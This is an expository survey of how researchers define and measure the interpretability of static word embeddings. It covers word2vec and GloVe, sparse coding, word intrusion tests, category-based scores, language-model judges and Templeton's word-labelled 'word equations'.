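# What It Means for a Word Embedding to Be Interpretable

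## Word vectors and the missing definition

A word embedding is a table that assigns each word a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. A program learns the table from a large body of text, using only information about which words occur near each other. Words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors. Each number in a vector is a coordinate (much of the literature says "dimension"), and a typical table has between 50 and 300 coordinates per word. It has far more rows, one for each word. *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) describes a table learned from 11.9 billion words of Wikipedia and newswire text that covers 1,291,146 distinct words.

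Large language models now do most language processing, but these tables are still used where a model must be small and fast, as Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?* Carlson and colleagues add that the tables suit applications where interpretability matters. This is slightly odd, because a reader can learn nothing from a row of 300 decimals. Researchers have been trying to make the numbers readable since at least 2012 and have developed many methods, but they haven't agreed on what "readable" means.

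### Learning a table from co-occurrence

Word2vec, the method that made word embeddings popular, works by prediction. In the version that Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) set out in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, every word $w$ has two vectors: $v_w$ for when it stands at the centre of a window of text, and $v'_w$ for when it is somebody else's neighbour. For each centre word $w$ and actual neighbour $c$, the program draws $k$ other words $n_1,\dots,n_k$ at random and adjusts the vectors so as to increase

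$$\log \sigma(v'_c \cdot v_w) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-v'_{n_i} \cdot v_w), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The dot is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The first term grows as the inner product of the word and its real neighbour increases, and the other terms grow as the inner products of the word and the random draws decrease. This method is called negative sampling, and Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 random words useful for small collections of text and 2 to 5 enough for large ones.

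It is possible to say what the inner products are aiming at. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, restate a result of Levy and Goldberg from 2014. With enough coordinates, and apart from some weighting factors, the best inner product for words $i$ and $j$ is

$$\log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

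where $P_{ij}$ is how often the two words occur together and $P_i P_j$ is how often they would do so by chance. This quantity is the pointwise mutual information. Two words that meet eight times as often as chance predicts should get an inner product of about 2.1 (the natural logarithm of 8), and two words that ignore each other should get zero. A few hundred coordinates cannot reproduce all of these values for a vocabulary of many thousands, so what training delivers is a compressed approximation.

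GloVe starts from the counts themselves. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, motivate it with the words "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of 6 billion words, the probability of meeting "solid" near "ice" is 8.9 times the probability of meeting it near "steam". For "gas" the ratio is 0.085. For "water", which goes with both, it is 1.36, and for "fashion", which goes with neither, 0.96. The ratios pick out the words that tell ice from steam, so Pennington and colleagues wanted differences between vectors to carry them: the vector for "ice" minus the vector for "steam" should have an inner product of roughly $\log 8.9 \approx 2.2$ with the context vector of "solid", about $-2.5$ with that of "gas", and close to zero with that of "fashion". Fitting the logarithm of each count $X_{ij}$ (how often word $j$ appears in the context of word $i$) achieves this:

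$$J = \sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\left(w_i \cdot \tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j - \log X_{ij}\right)^2.$$

Here $w_i$ is a word vector, $\tilde{w}_j$ is a context vector, and the two $b$ terms are single numbers that account for how common each word is. The weight $f$ rises from zero and levels off at 1 once a pair has occurred 100 times, so rare and noisy pairs have little influence and very frequent ones do not dominate.

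### What cosine similarity measures

The usual way to compare two word vectors is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

which is the inner product after scaling both vectors to length 1. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and $-1$ when they point in opposite directions. Length drops out: (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. Mikolov and colleagues used it to solve analogies. They took the vector for "Madrid", subtracted "Spain", added "France", and found that the closest word vector to the result was "Paris". Similarity benchmarks rely on it too. Researchers collect people's ratings of how alike two words are and check whether the cosines put the pairs in the same order. By that measure the 300-coordinate GloVe table of 2014 reaches a rank correlation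 of 0.371 on one standard list, SimLex-999, and 0.737 on another, MEN, in the tests that Carlson and colleagues ran.

These evaluations all test the arrangement of the vectors as a whole, and none of them shows what the 57th number in a vector means. Suppose two words have vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), whose cosine is 0.8. Rotating the whole space by 45 degrees turns them into roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (0.14, 0.99), which changes every number but leaves the cosine at 0.8. The word2vec objective also depends only on inner products, so it has the same value before and after the rotation. Karkada and colleagues write of their close approximation to this objective that there is "no privileged coordinate basis".

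### Why a single coordinate is hard to read

Older methods did not have this problem. In the Hyperspace Analogue to Language (1996), each coordinate of a word's vector counts how often the word occurs with one particular other word. Each coordinate is easy to interpret because it is labeled with that other word, such as "river" or "money". The drawback is that the vector is as long as the vocabulary and consists mostly of zeros. Word2vec and GloVe compress the same sort of information into a few hundred coordinates, which no longer correspond to particular words.

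In *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017) trained a 300-coordinate GloVe table on English Wikipedia and compared it with 110 human-made categories of words, such as jobs, cars and cooking. Words for jobs average 0.38 on coordinate 221, but the whole vocabulary averages 0.37, so the high average is not specific to jobs. On coordinate 57, job words average 0.44 against $-0.05$ for the vocabulary, so that coordinate does reflect jobs in some way. On coordinate 133, car words have nearly the same average as all words ($-0.08$ against $-0.04$), but they are clustered more tightly (a standard deviation of 0.15 against 0.35). The coordinate may therefore encode something about cars, but a person who looked at its highest and lowest words would be unlikely to find it. In general, Şenel and colleagues found that the meaning of a category is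 spread unevenly over many coordinates.

Other directions in the same space can be much easier to interpret. Karkada and colleagues trained word2vec on Wikipedia and computed the principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. The words nearest the first three suggest biography, government and geography. But the words nearest the hundredth include "northern", "worker", "laid", "Ireland" and "oak", which have no obvious theme.

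Single coordinates may sometimes be interpretable, at least in larger models. In *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, Karwa and Singh (2025) gave the language model BERT 1,000 pairs of sentences that differed only by a negation ("The project is successful", "The project is not successful"). Thirteen coordinates scored at least 0.8 on the paper's 0-to-1 scale of relevance to the contrast. Results for pairs that differed by a synonym were close to those for unrelated sentences. The study used averaged sentence vectors rather than rows of a word table, so its results qualify the claim about word embeddings without refuting it.

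### Word tables, token tables and vectors in context

BERT makes it necessary to clarify the word "embedding", since people use it for several different objects. In a word2vec or GloVe table, a word has one vector wherever it appears. Xue and colleagues point out that the verb "run" and the noun "run" share a vector. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the stock example of "bank", whose single vector has to represent both the place that holds money and the side of a river. Such vectors are called static, and from here on "word embedding" will mean a static table.

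A language model also contains a table with a row for each token, which is a whole word or a piece of one. The model first looks up the row for each token in its input. The language models Pythia and OLMo share a vocabulary of 50,688 tokens, of which about 28,000 are full words or beginnings of words, according to Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*. Training shapes this table together with the rest of the network, but the table comes to resemble a word embedding quite early. In Pythia, its match with human similarity ratings levels off within 10,000 training steps. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted the token table of another model, RoBERTa, into 200 clusters and found 67 whose members were clearly related in meaning, including clusters of body parts,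 cities and time zones. Many of the other clusters contained only word fragments and special symbols.

After the lookup, the model's layers mix in information from the surrounding text, so each occurrence of a word gets its own vector. The vector for "bank" beside "withdraw" then differs from the vector for "bank" beside "swimmer". In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that one fixed vector could account for less than 5 percent of the variation in a word's contextual vectors, on average, in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Even a perfect reading of a static table would therefore leave most of what happens inside such models unexplained.

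### Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

One popular remedy for unreadable coordinates is to rewrite each dense vector, in which nearly every coordinate is nonzero, as a short recipe. Sparse coding takes a large set of vectors $b_1, b_2, \dots$, which may be fixed in advance or learned, and looks for weights $s_j$ that minimise

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_j s_j b_j \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_j |s_j|.$$

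The first part is the squared reconstruction error, the gap between the original vector $x$ and the weighted sum meant to replace it. The second part adds a penalty proportional to the absolute size of each weight. For a single $b$ of length 1 with $x \cdot b = c$, the best weight is $c$ moved towards zero by $\alpha/2$, or exactly zero when $c$ lies within $\alpha/2$ of zero. With $\alpha = 0.35$, an inner product of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.325, and an inner product of 0.1 gives a weight of zero. A penalty on squared weights would shrink them without setting any to zero. Adly Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, applied sparse coding to 300-coordinate vectors, using the vectors of ordinary words as the set so that every new coordinate had a name. The new vectors had an average of 127 nonzero entries at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 20 at $\alpha = 0.35$.

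A sparse autoencoder reaches a similar result with a neural network. An encoder turns the dense vector $x$ into a longer list of activations, for instance $h = \max(0, Wx + b)$, and a decoder maps $h$ back to an approximation of $x$. Training adjusts both to make the approximation accurate, while a penalty keeps most of the activations at or near zero. A trained encoder produces the activations in one step, whereas sparse coding has to solve a small optimisation problem for every word. In 2018, Subramanian and colleagues applied such a network to existing word embeddings. The units are unlabelled, so a person has to look at the words that activate each one and decide what they have in common. Sparsity leaves fewer active units to interpret for each word, but it does not guarantee that those units mean anything.

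### The problem as Templeton put it

Templeton ends *Word Equations* by acknowledging three gaps. The first concerns the word intrusion test, the standard way to score how interpretable a coordinate is. A judge sees five words, four of them high on the coordinate and one low, and has to pick out the one that doesn't belong. One of Templeton's examples is "beetle", "insect", "devote", "bee", "ants". Templeton considers the test effective but says that it does not give a complete view of interpretability.

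The second complaint is that nobody can measure interpretability where it would be most useful, in building downstream classifiers, which take word vectors as input and sort texts into categories. The intrusion test could miss problems that arise there. Suppose a classifier of film reviews adds up the vectors of all the words in a review, and one coordinate passes the test easily because its highest-scoring words are insects. A 200-word review that never mentions an insect might still average 0.02 per word on that coordinate, for a total of 4, while the word "beetle" might contribute only 0.9. The classifier's input from the "insect" coordinate would then have very little to do with insects. The judges would not have noticed, because they saw only the top of the list and one word from the bottom.

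The third and most basic complaint, made by Templeton, is that the field has no theory that settles when a word embedding counts as interpretable. Researchers do use the term in different ways. For Templeton, a coordinate is interpretable if it comes with a hint that a person can understand. Şenel and colleagues ask how well coordinates line up with categories that people have drawn up. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, say that word2vec's coordinates do not correspond to interpretable features but that directions through the space do, such as the one from bad to good. They tested such directions in the token tables of Google's Gemma 3 models, and the positions of 301 words along them correlated with survey ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7. The same kind of table can therefore count as opaque or readable depending on the definition,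 even when researchers agree on the facts.

A definition would have to meet at least four criteria to settle the matter. These criteria come from the difficulties above, and Templeton does not propose them.

1. It would say what the interpretation is an interpretation of: a coordinate, the whole vector of a word, a direction, or a model built on top. Much of the apparent disagreement about word2vec disappears once this is clear.
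2. It would say for whom. A cluster of tokens such as "EDT", "PDT" and "BST" is obvious to a person who knows time zones and is noise to one who does not.
3. It would yield a test that an embedding can fail. "Humans can make sense of it" does not qualify until somebody says which humans, what they have to do and what counts as success.
4. It would tell a user something about models built on the vectors, for example what a classifier's weights mean or how its output will change when a word in the input changes.

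Word intrusion does well on the third of these and reasonably well on the first, since its object is clearly the coordinate. Whoever recruits the judges chooses the audience. The test provides no information about the classifier, which is the reason most people want a readable embedding.

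## Coordinates whose top words belong together

Researchers usually call a coordinate interpretable if a person can recognise the few words with the highest values on it as a group. An embedding is interpretable to the extent that its coordinates are. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) rejects GloVe and word2vec because the top words of their coordinates do not form a coherent group.

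On one of the GloVe coordinates where "mathematics" has its largest values, the top words are "robes", "tito", "aviation", "backward" and "dioceses", which have no obvious connection to mathematics or to each other. After a sparse autoencoder transformed the GloVe vectors, one of the word's leading coordinates had the top words "mathematical", "equations", "theory" and "quantum". *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, 2012) reports the same problem of unrelated top words for "pear". The nearest neighbours of "pear" in the dense vectors were "mango", "plum" and other fruit, so the vectors held information about its meaning. But on the coordinate where "pear" had its largest value, the top words included "action", "records" and "government".

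This definition does not specify who has to recognise the group or how to check. Researchers settle both points with the word intrusion test, which *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls the "de facto" evaluation of interpretability.

### From topics to word vectors

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, devised the test for topic models, which find themes in a collection of documents without human labels. Each topic is a probability distribution over words, and each document is a mixture of topics. Researchers used to compare these models by how well they predicted documents kept out of training, and assumed that the topics made sense to people. Chang and colleagues used their test to check that assumption.

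1. Pick a topic at random and take its five most probable words.
2. Add an intruder, a word with low probability in this topic but high probability in some other topic.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask a person which one does not belong.

Low probability in the topic makes it unlikely that the intruder belongs to the group by accident. High probability elsewhere stops people from rejecting the intruder merely because it is a rare word. Most people pick "apple" out of "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow". Faced with "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire", they can only guess, and a guess is right one time in six. The score for topic $k$ of model $m$ is the fraction of people who find the intruder,

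$$\mathrm{MP}_k^m = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}\left(i_{k,s}^m = \omega_k^m\right),$$

where $S$ is the number of people, $\omega_k^m$ is the true intruder, $i_{k,s}^m$ is the word that person $s$ chose, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. Eight people judged each set. One topic from the *New York Times* had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" as its top words. Seven of the eight people chose "taxis", so the topic scored 0.125 at best.

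Of the three topic models that Chang and colleagues compared, the correlated topic model generally had the best predictive fit but the least clear topics, as measured by intrusion scores. Scores also tended to be lower when the words had many dictionary senses (a rank correlation of −0.235).

Three years later Murphy and colleagues adapted the test to word vectors, replacing topics with coordinates and a word's probability with its value on the coordinate. Each set contained a coordinate's top five words and an intruder from the bottom half of its ranking that was also in the top 10 percent on some other coordinate. One set was "bathroom", "closet", "attic", "balcony", "quickly" and "toilet". Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, judged each set, and the majority decided. Murphy and colleagues compared a dense table with one they made by sparse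 coding without negative weights. With 300 coordinates each, the sparse table scored 92 percent and the dense one 46 percent. The sparse table also scored higher at 50 and 1,000 coordinates.

Some of the correct answers may reflect grammar, because neither Templeton nor Murphy and colleagues required the intruder to be the same part of speech as the other words. In the bathroom example, "quickly" is the only adverb in a set of nouns, so a judge could pick it out without noticing that the other words are parts of a house. The same is true of "devote" among the insects in Templeton's example. Chang and colleagues told their participants to attend to meaning and disregard syntax and spelling, while Templeton told annotators only that four of the words were "similar in some way".

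### Templeton's experiment

Templeton began with the 20,000 most frequent words and dropped capitalised words, single letters and anything with unusual characters. Each test set contained the four words with the highest values on a randomly chosen coordinate and one random word from the bottom half. Three Mechanical Turk annotators tried to pick out the random word in each set. With five options, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.20.

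The experiment covered three kinds of vectors. The first were dense vectors from fastText, a relative of word2vec. The second came from an earlier sparse coding method by Faruqui and colleagues, which learns its own building-block vectors. The third were Templeton's sparse codes, in which each coordinate has a word as its label. Annotators judged the third kind both with and without the labels shown.

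| Vectors | Accuracy | 95% interval | Share recognised, allowing for guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fastText | 0.31 | 0.27–0.34 | 0.14 |
| Learned sparse codes | 0.77 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.71 |
| Word-labelled codes | 0.80 | 0.77–0.83 | 0.75 |
| Word-labelled codes, label shown | 0.84 | 0.81–0.86 | 0.80 |

The last column roughly corrects for guessing, which Templeton does not do. If annotators recognise a share $q$ of the intruders and guess at the rest, their accuracy is $q + (1-q)/5$, so $q$ is the accuracy minus 0.2, divided by 0.8. By this estimate, they saw a real pattern in about one in seven dense coordinates.

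Templeton reports two significant differences. Word-labelled codes with the label shown scored higher than learned codes (p = .00055) and higher than the same codes with the label hidden (p = .040). Templeton does not report a significant difference between 0.80 and 0.77, whose intervals overlap. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that sparse coordinates have more coherent top words than dense ones, and some evidence that a label helps. It does not establish that word-labelled coordinates are more coherent than learned ones, because the comparison with p = .00055 both changes the coordinates and adds a hint. The hint also changes the task, since an annotator who sees "ant" can look for the word unrelated to ants without working out what the other four have in common.

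Templeton's 0.80 should not be compared directly with the 92 percent of Murphy and colleagues, because Templeton counted individual answers and they counted majority votes. If three independent judges are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. The studies also differed in the number of options and the rule for choosing intruders.

### A vocabulary of 323,000 words

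Researchers usually trim the vocabulary before they run the test. Templeton's 20,000 words are typical. Subramanian and colleagues used 15,000, and Murphy and colleagues started from 40,000. Trimming makes the task easier because judges see a coordinate's highest-scoring common words instead of its highest-scoring words overall, which may be obscure.

In *Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?*, Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues (2022) kept all 323,000 words and multi-word names that occurred at least ten times in a corpus of 330 million tokens of French news. They tested the SPINE autoencoder with 1,000 coordinates and two versions of their own method, SINr. SINr groups words that occur together into communities and records how strongly each word connects to each community. Nineteen master's students in language processing judged sets of three top words and one intruder. They did not have to commit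 to an answer, and could mark a word as only probably the intruder.

The students identified the intruder without hesitation in 36 percent of the SPINE sets and in 31 and 35 percent of the sets from the two SINr versions. Including cases where they hesitated between the intruder and another word raises the figures to 56, 53 and 60 percent. Agreement between students was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some sets were hard even though the words belonged together. One consisted of "droit" (law), "mort" (death) and "peine" (penalty), with "fortune" as the intruder. The connection is hard to see unless the reader thinks of "peine de mort", the death penalty.

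SPINE had scored 75 percent in the original English evaluation. Prouteau and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the size of the vocabulary, but part of it comes from letting judges give undecided answers. If everyone who wavered between the intruder and another word had picked one of the two at random, and everyone who saw no odd word out had guessed among the four, SPINE would have scored about 51 percent, still 24 points lower than in English. The larger vocabulary is a plausible cause of this remaining gap, but the language, the corpus and the number of top words changed too. Isolating the effect of vocabulary size would require testing a small and a large vocabulary with the same protocol.

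### Scoring coordinates against category lists

Şenel and colleagues object that the intrusion test needs new human judgements for every coordinate and gives only a yes or no answer. The second objection applies more to majority votes than to the original score, which could take nine values with eight judges. They propose collecting human judgements once, as lists of related words, and having a program check every new embedding against them. For the lists they used their 110 categories, which they adapted from an educational website. The categories contain 6,559 distinct words and average 91 words each.

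For coordinate $i$ and category $j$, the score at the top end of the coordinate is

$$IS_{i,j}^{+} = \frac{\left|S_j \cap V_i^{+}(\lambda n_j)\right|}{n_j} \times 100.$$

Here $S_j$ is the set of words in category $j$, $n_j$ is the number of words in it, and $V_i^{+}(\lambda n_j)$ is the set of the $\lambda n_j$ words with the highest values on coordinate $i$. $IS_{i,j}^{-}$ is computed the same way from the words with the lowest values. A coordinate's score is the highest of these scores across all categories and both ends, and the embedding's score is the average over its coordinates.

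The parameter $\lambda$ controls how far down the ranking the program checks. For a category of 20 words, $\lambda = 1$ means the program checks the coordinate's top 20 words, and if 5 of them are in the category, the score is 25. With $\lambda = 5$ it checks the top 100, and if 12 of them are in the category, the score is 60. Şenel and colleagues recommend 5, and treat 1 as the strict setting and 10 as a relaxed one. At their recommended setting, a coordinate can score a perfect 100 even if 80 of the 100 words checked are outside the category. Those 80 words could all rank above the category words, and a human judge would then see no category.

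With all 110 categories and $\lambda = 5$, GloVe scores 12.0 and a table of random numbers scores 5.1. For a category of average size, chance alone would put only about 0.9 percent of the words in the range that the program checks. The random table scores much higher than that because the program keeps the best of 220 attempts (110 categories at two ends).

The scores also depend heavily on the lists. GloVe scored 12.0 with all 110 categories but 8.4 with 30 chosen at random. When Şenel and colleagues kept all the categories but only the 40 percent of words nearest the centre of each, GloVe fell to 8.9 while the random table rose to 6.7. GloVe's lead over the random table shrank from 6.9 points to 2.2, although the embedding had not changed. They also built a table whose coordinates correspond to the categories, and it scored 71.3. This confirms that the construction works, but it is a poor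 comparison with GloVe because they used the same lists to build the table and to score it.

A coordinate gets no credit for a clear group of top words if the category lists don't include that group. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (Musil and Mareček, 2024) describes a direction whose top words are the surnames of famous people called David, a group that no ordinary list of categories would include.

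### Language models as judges

Musil and Mareček used the same intrusion test with different judges. They trained 512-coordinate word2vec vectors on news text, then made a second version with independent component analysis, which chooses new axes for the same space. They tested the top and bottom of each coordinate separately, for a total of 1,024 tests per table.

Three human annotators found the intruder in 31 percent of the word2vec tests and 42 percent of the tests on independent components, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. They agreed on the right word in 9 percent of the word2vec tests and on the same wrong word in 12 percent. People evidently see groups in word2vec's top words, but often not the group that the coordinate represents. For the independent components, the figures were 19 and 8 percent. Musil and Mareček think 42 percent is a better result than it appears,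 because most components seem to have a meaning at only one end. They put the practical maximum at about 50 percent, though lucky guesses on the meaningless ends would bring it closer to 60.

Musil and Mareček then gave the test to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, asking which of five words did not fit. The model tended to choose words at certain positions in the list, so they asked each question five times, with the intruder in a different position each time, and required at least three correct answers to pass. GPT-3.5 passed 46 percent of the tests on independent components, 28 percent of those on word2vec and 27 percent of those on principal components. In a more limited trial, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on independent components and about the same on word2vec.

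The model and the human annotators therefore rank the two tables in the same order, but their percentages are not directly comparable. A model that made a new random guess each time would get at least three out of five right only about 6 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a single human guess.

Researchers now use the same idea to evaluate sparse autoencoders trained on the internal activity of language models. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested units from autoencoders on four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. These units respond to words in context, so a judge needs to see passages. Each test has five 32-token passages with some tokens highlighted. Four of the passages activate the unit and one does not. These four come from the same tenth of the unit's activation strengths, which lets Paulo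 and Belrose score strong and weak activations separately.

Human accuracy averaged 65 percent over 56 units, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Accuracy was above 80 percent on a third of the units and below 30 percent on one in seven. The judges were the paper's authors, who knew the task far better than paid outside annotators would.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 took the same test, and its scores for the units had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ones. On a smaller set of 40 units, the scores of two people correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one of them and 0.69 with the other. The figures for this smaller set are rough because each person saw only three to five tests per unit. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, got only 27 percent right, and its scores correlated less with the human ones. People generally found the units easier to interpret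 than Claude did. Paulo and Belrose welcome this because it suggests that Claude was not succeeding by using patterns that people cannot see.

They also hold that the test measures whether a person can intuitively tell what activates a unit from what does not. They consider a unit that passes interpretable, even if nobody can put its meaning into a sentence. Templeton's definition is stricter because it requires a hint.

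### Coherence metrics and human judgement

It takes even less work to do without a judge and calculate how often a coordinate's top words occur together in text. Topic modellers call such figures coherence scores. Subramanian and colleagues used one to choose the settings of SPINE because there was earlier evidence that it correlates with human evaluation. They found that settings with very coherent top words reconstructed the original vectors badly, which hurt performance in other tasks. They therefore capped the reconstruction error and looked for the most coherent setting below the cap.

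Recent results from topic models give reason for caution about choosing a model by its coherence score. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) fitted six kinds of topic model to 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals and had five philosophy undergraduates take the intrusion test on the topics. Top2Vec had the best coherence scores (0.72 to 0.80, depending on the number of topics) but the worst intrusion accuracy, 0.693. BERTopic had the best accuracy, 0.900, with coherence scores of only 0.52 to 0.62.

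The students agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.688), so careless judging is an unlikely explanation. Unequal difficulty is more plausible, because Prouteau and colleagues matched the intruders to the top words in frequency but not in meaning. Accuracy was slightly lower when the intruder was closer in meaning to the top words (a correlation of −0.145), but correcting for this did not change the order of the models. The confidence intervals are wide, and the corpus is full of technical vocabulary, so the result may not carry over to news or encyclopedia text. It also concerns only one coherence score, which is not the one behind SPINE. Even so, there is currently better evidence for replacing human judges with a language model that takes the intrusion test than with a co-occurrence score.

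### The case for the test

The intrusion test is cheap. Murphy and colleagues paid one cent per answer, so three answers on each of 300 coordinates cost nine dollars. Other groups can repeat the test on new vectors without agreeing on a theory of meaning, and a language model can now give most of the answers.

The test also separates dense from sparse vectors. Murphy and colleagues found a 46-point gap between them, and Templeton found a gap of the same size using different vectors, intruder rules and ways of counting. No plausible quirk of either protocol would produce differences that large. For years, researchers had relied on a few chosen examples to claim that dense coordinates were unreadable, and the test let them measure how readable those coordinates were.

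A low score shows that people cannot interpret those coordinates from their top words, but a high score is harder to draw conclusions from because judges see so little of each coordinate.

### What the judges do not see

In Murphy and colleagues' 300-coordinate sparse table, the average coordinate is nonzero for about 3,400 words, but a judge in an intrusion test sees only five of them. The score is the same whether the other words are weaker members of the same group or unrelated to it. The test omits even more of a dense coordinate, because every word has a value on it. It would never show the car words that Şenel and colleagues found bunched near the middle of one GloVe coordinate.

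Paulo and Belrose's passage tests give some idea of what happens further down the ranking. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower for the weakest activations than for the strongest, but still well above chance. For the clearest units, it was above 75 percent even at the weak end. In another version of the test, all five passages activated the unit, four at one strength and the fifth at another, and judges had to pick out the fifth. If a unit meant the same thing at every strength, judges would do no better than guess. Llama 3.1 70B succeeded 51 percent of the time when the odd passage was from the weakest activations and the other four were from the strongest. So strong and weak activations of the same unit can differ noticeably in content. These units were inside a language model, but a researcher could run the same check on a word table by drawing test words from the middle of the ranking.

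The intrusion test also doesn't detect overlap between coordinates. An embedding with 300 coordinates that all had fruit at the top would pass perfectly and be almost useless. Milder overlap occurs in the sparse table of Murphy and colleagues, where one of the two strongest coordinates for "pear" has the top words "raspberry", "peach" and "pear", and the other has "peaches", "apricots" and "pears". In a 2026 study, Prouteau and colleagues devised a companion test for overlap, in which a judge sees eight words and decides whether they come from one topic or from two similar ones. Top2Vec, which had done worst on intrusion, did best on this test.

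Judges also learn nothing about how coordinates combine to describe a word. In the same sparse table, "motorbike" has 0.69 on a coordinate of bikes, 0.35 on one of canoes, scooters and skateboards, 0.15 on one of cars and dealerships, 0.10 on one of attorneys and malpractice, and 0.08 on one of motor racing. All five groups are easy to recognise, but it is less obvious why "motorbike" has any weight on the attorney coordinate. Murphy and colleagues reasonably suggest accidents and litigation, but no judge in the experiment had to work that out or decide whether 0.10 was a sensible amount.

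Chang and colleagues did have a test for this kind of question. In what they called topic intrusion, a person read the title and opening sentences of a document and saw four topics, each represented by its top eight words. Three were the document's main topics and one was an intruder with a small share. The score compared the share of the true intruder with the share of the topic that the person picked, on a logarithmic scale:

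$$\mathrm{TLO}_d = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\log \hat\theta_{d,*} - \log \hat\theta_{d,s}\right).$$

Here $\hat\theta_{d,*}$ is the true intruder's share of document $d$, and $\hat\theta_{d,s}$ is the share of the topic that person $s$ chose. Someone who finds the intruder contributes zero. Someone who chooses a topic with a 20 percent share, when the intruder's share is 0.2 percent, contributes $\log 0.01$, or about −4.6. A version for word vectors would show a judge "motorbike" with the top words of four coordinates and ask which coordinate does not describe the word. Murphy and colleagues adopted only the word test.

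## Coordinates that carry a name

In an intrusion test, the judge has to work out what a coordinate's top words have in common. A stricter definition of interpretability requires every coordinate to have a description fixed before anyone looks at those words. The description can be a word, a pair of opposites, a thesaurus heading or a question. Templeton calls this description a hint and calls coordinates that have one "inherently interpretable". Because hints are fixed in advance, people don't have to inspect and name hundreds of coordinates, and they can't choose a name just because it fits the five words shown.

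In the Hyperspace Analogue to Language, a coordinate's name fully described what it counted. Newer methods try to restore names without making the vectors as long as the vocabulary. In these methods, a name describes its coordinate less exactly and can be wrong.

### Templeton's word equations

Templeton rewrites each word's vector as a weighted sum of other words' vectors, so each weight corresponds to a word. Templeton starts with 300-coordinate fastText vectors for the 30,000 most frequent words, subtracts their mean, and scales each vector to length 1. The method then has five steps.

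1. Choose 3,000 label words. Templeton drops capitalised words, words outside a standard English vocabulary, and everything except nouns, verbs and adjectives, which leaves about 11,000 candidates. A program picks from these one at a time. It prefers words that are similar to much of the vocabulary, but gives less credit for similarity to words that its earlier choices already cover.
2. Build 11 grammatical vectors. Six are the average vectors of nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and numbers, and one is the average of all capitalised words. Three are average differences, between singular and plural nouns, present and past tense, and present tense and participle, each based on about 50 hand-picked pairs. The last, which Templeton calls C0, is the direction along which the vectors vary most. Earlier research linked it to words that are common in every context, such as "the".
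3. Make the grammatical vectors orthogonal (at right angles to each other). The Gram–Schmidt process does this by going through them in order and subtracting from each one whatever overlaps with those before it.
4. Subtract the grammatical part from each of the 3,000 label vectors and rescale what is left to length 1. Half of the vectors lose less than 20 percent of their length, and none loses more than half.
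5. Encode each word. Its grammatical weights are its inner products with the 11 grammatical vectors. After subtracting that part, the program applies sparse coding to the remainder $r$.

If $g_1,\dots,g_{11}$ are the grammatical vectors and $b_1,\dots,b_{3000}$ the label vectors, the result for a word with vector $x$ is

$$x \approx \sum_{i=1}^{11} (x \cdot g_i)\, g_i + \sum_{j=1}^{3000} s_j b_j, \qquad r = x - \sum_{i=1}^{11} (x \cdot g_i)\, g_i,$$

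where sparse coding, with its penalty $\alpha$, chooses the weights $s_j$ so that the second sum approximates $r$. Templeton added the grammatical vectors because, in early experiments, each label carried a mixture of grammar and meaning. A word such as "reefs" could then have received weight on unrelated plural nouns simply because it is plural.

### Reading the equation for "carbon"

Templeton's main example is a randomly chosen word, "carbon". Its equation has 20 terms, nine of which are words:

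$$\begin{aligned}\text{carbon} \approx\; & 0.79\,\text{nitrogen} + 0.30\,\text{fossil} + 0.13\,\text{wood} + 0.11\,\text{global} + 0.10\,\text{atoms} \\ & + 0.092\,\text{aluminum} + 0.073\,\text{greenhouse} + 0.046\,\text{forestry} + 0.017\,\text{sink} + \text{grammar}.\end{aligned}$$

The other 11 terms are grammatical. The largest are −0.38 for capitalisation, −0.21 for nouns and 0.16 for adjectives.

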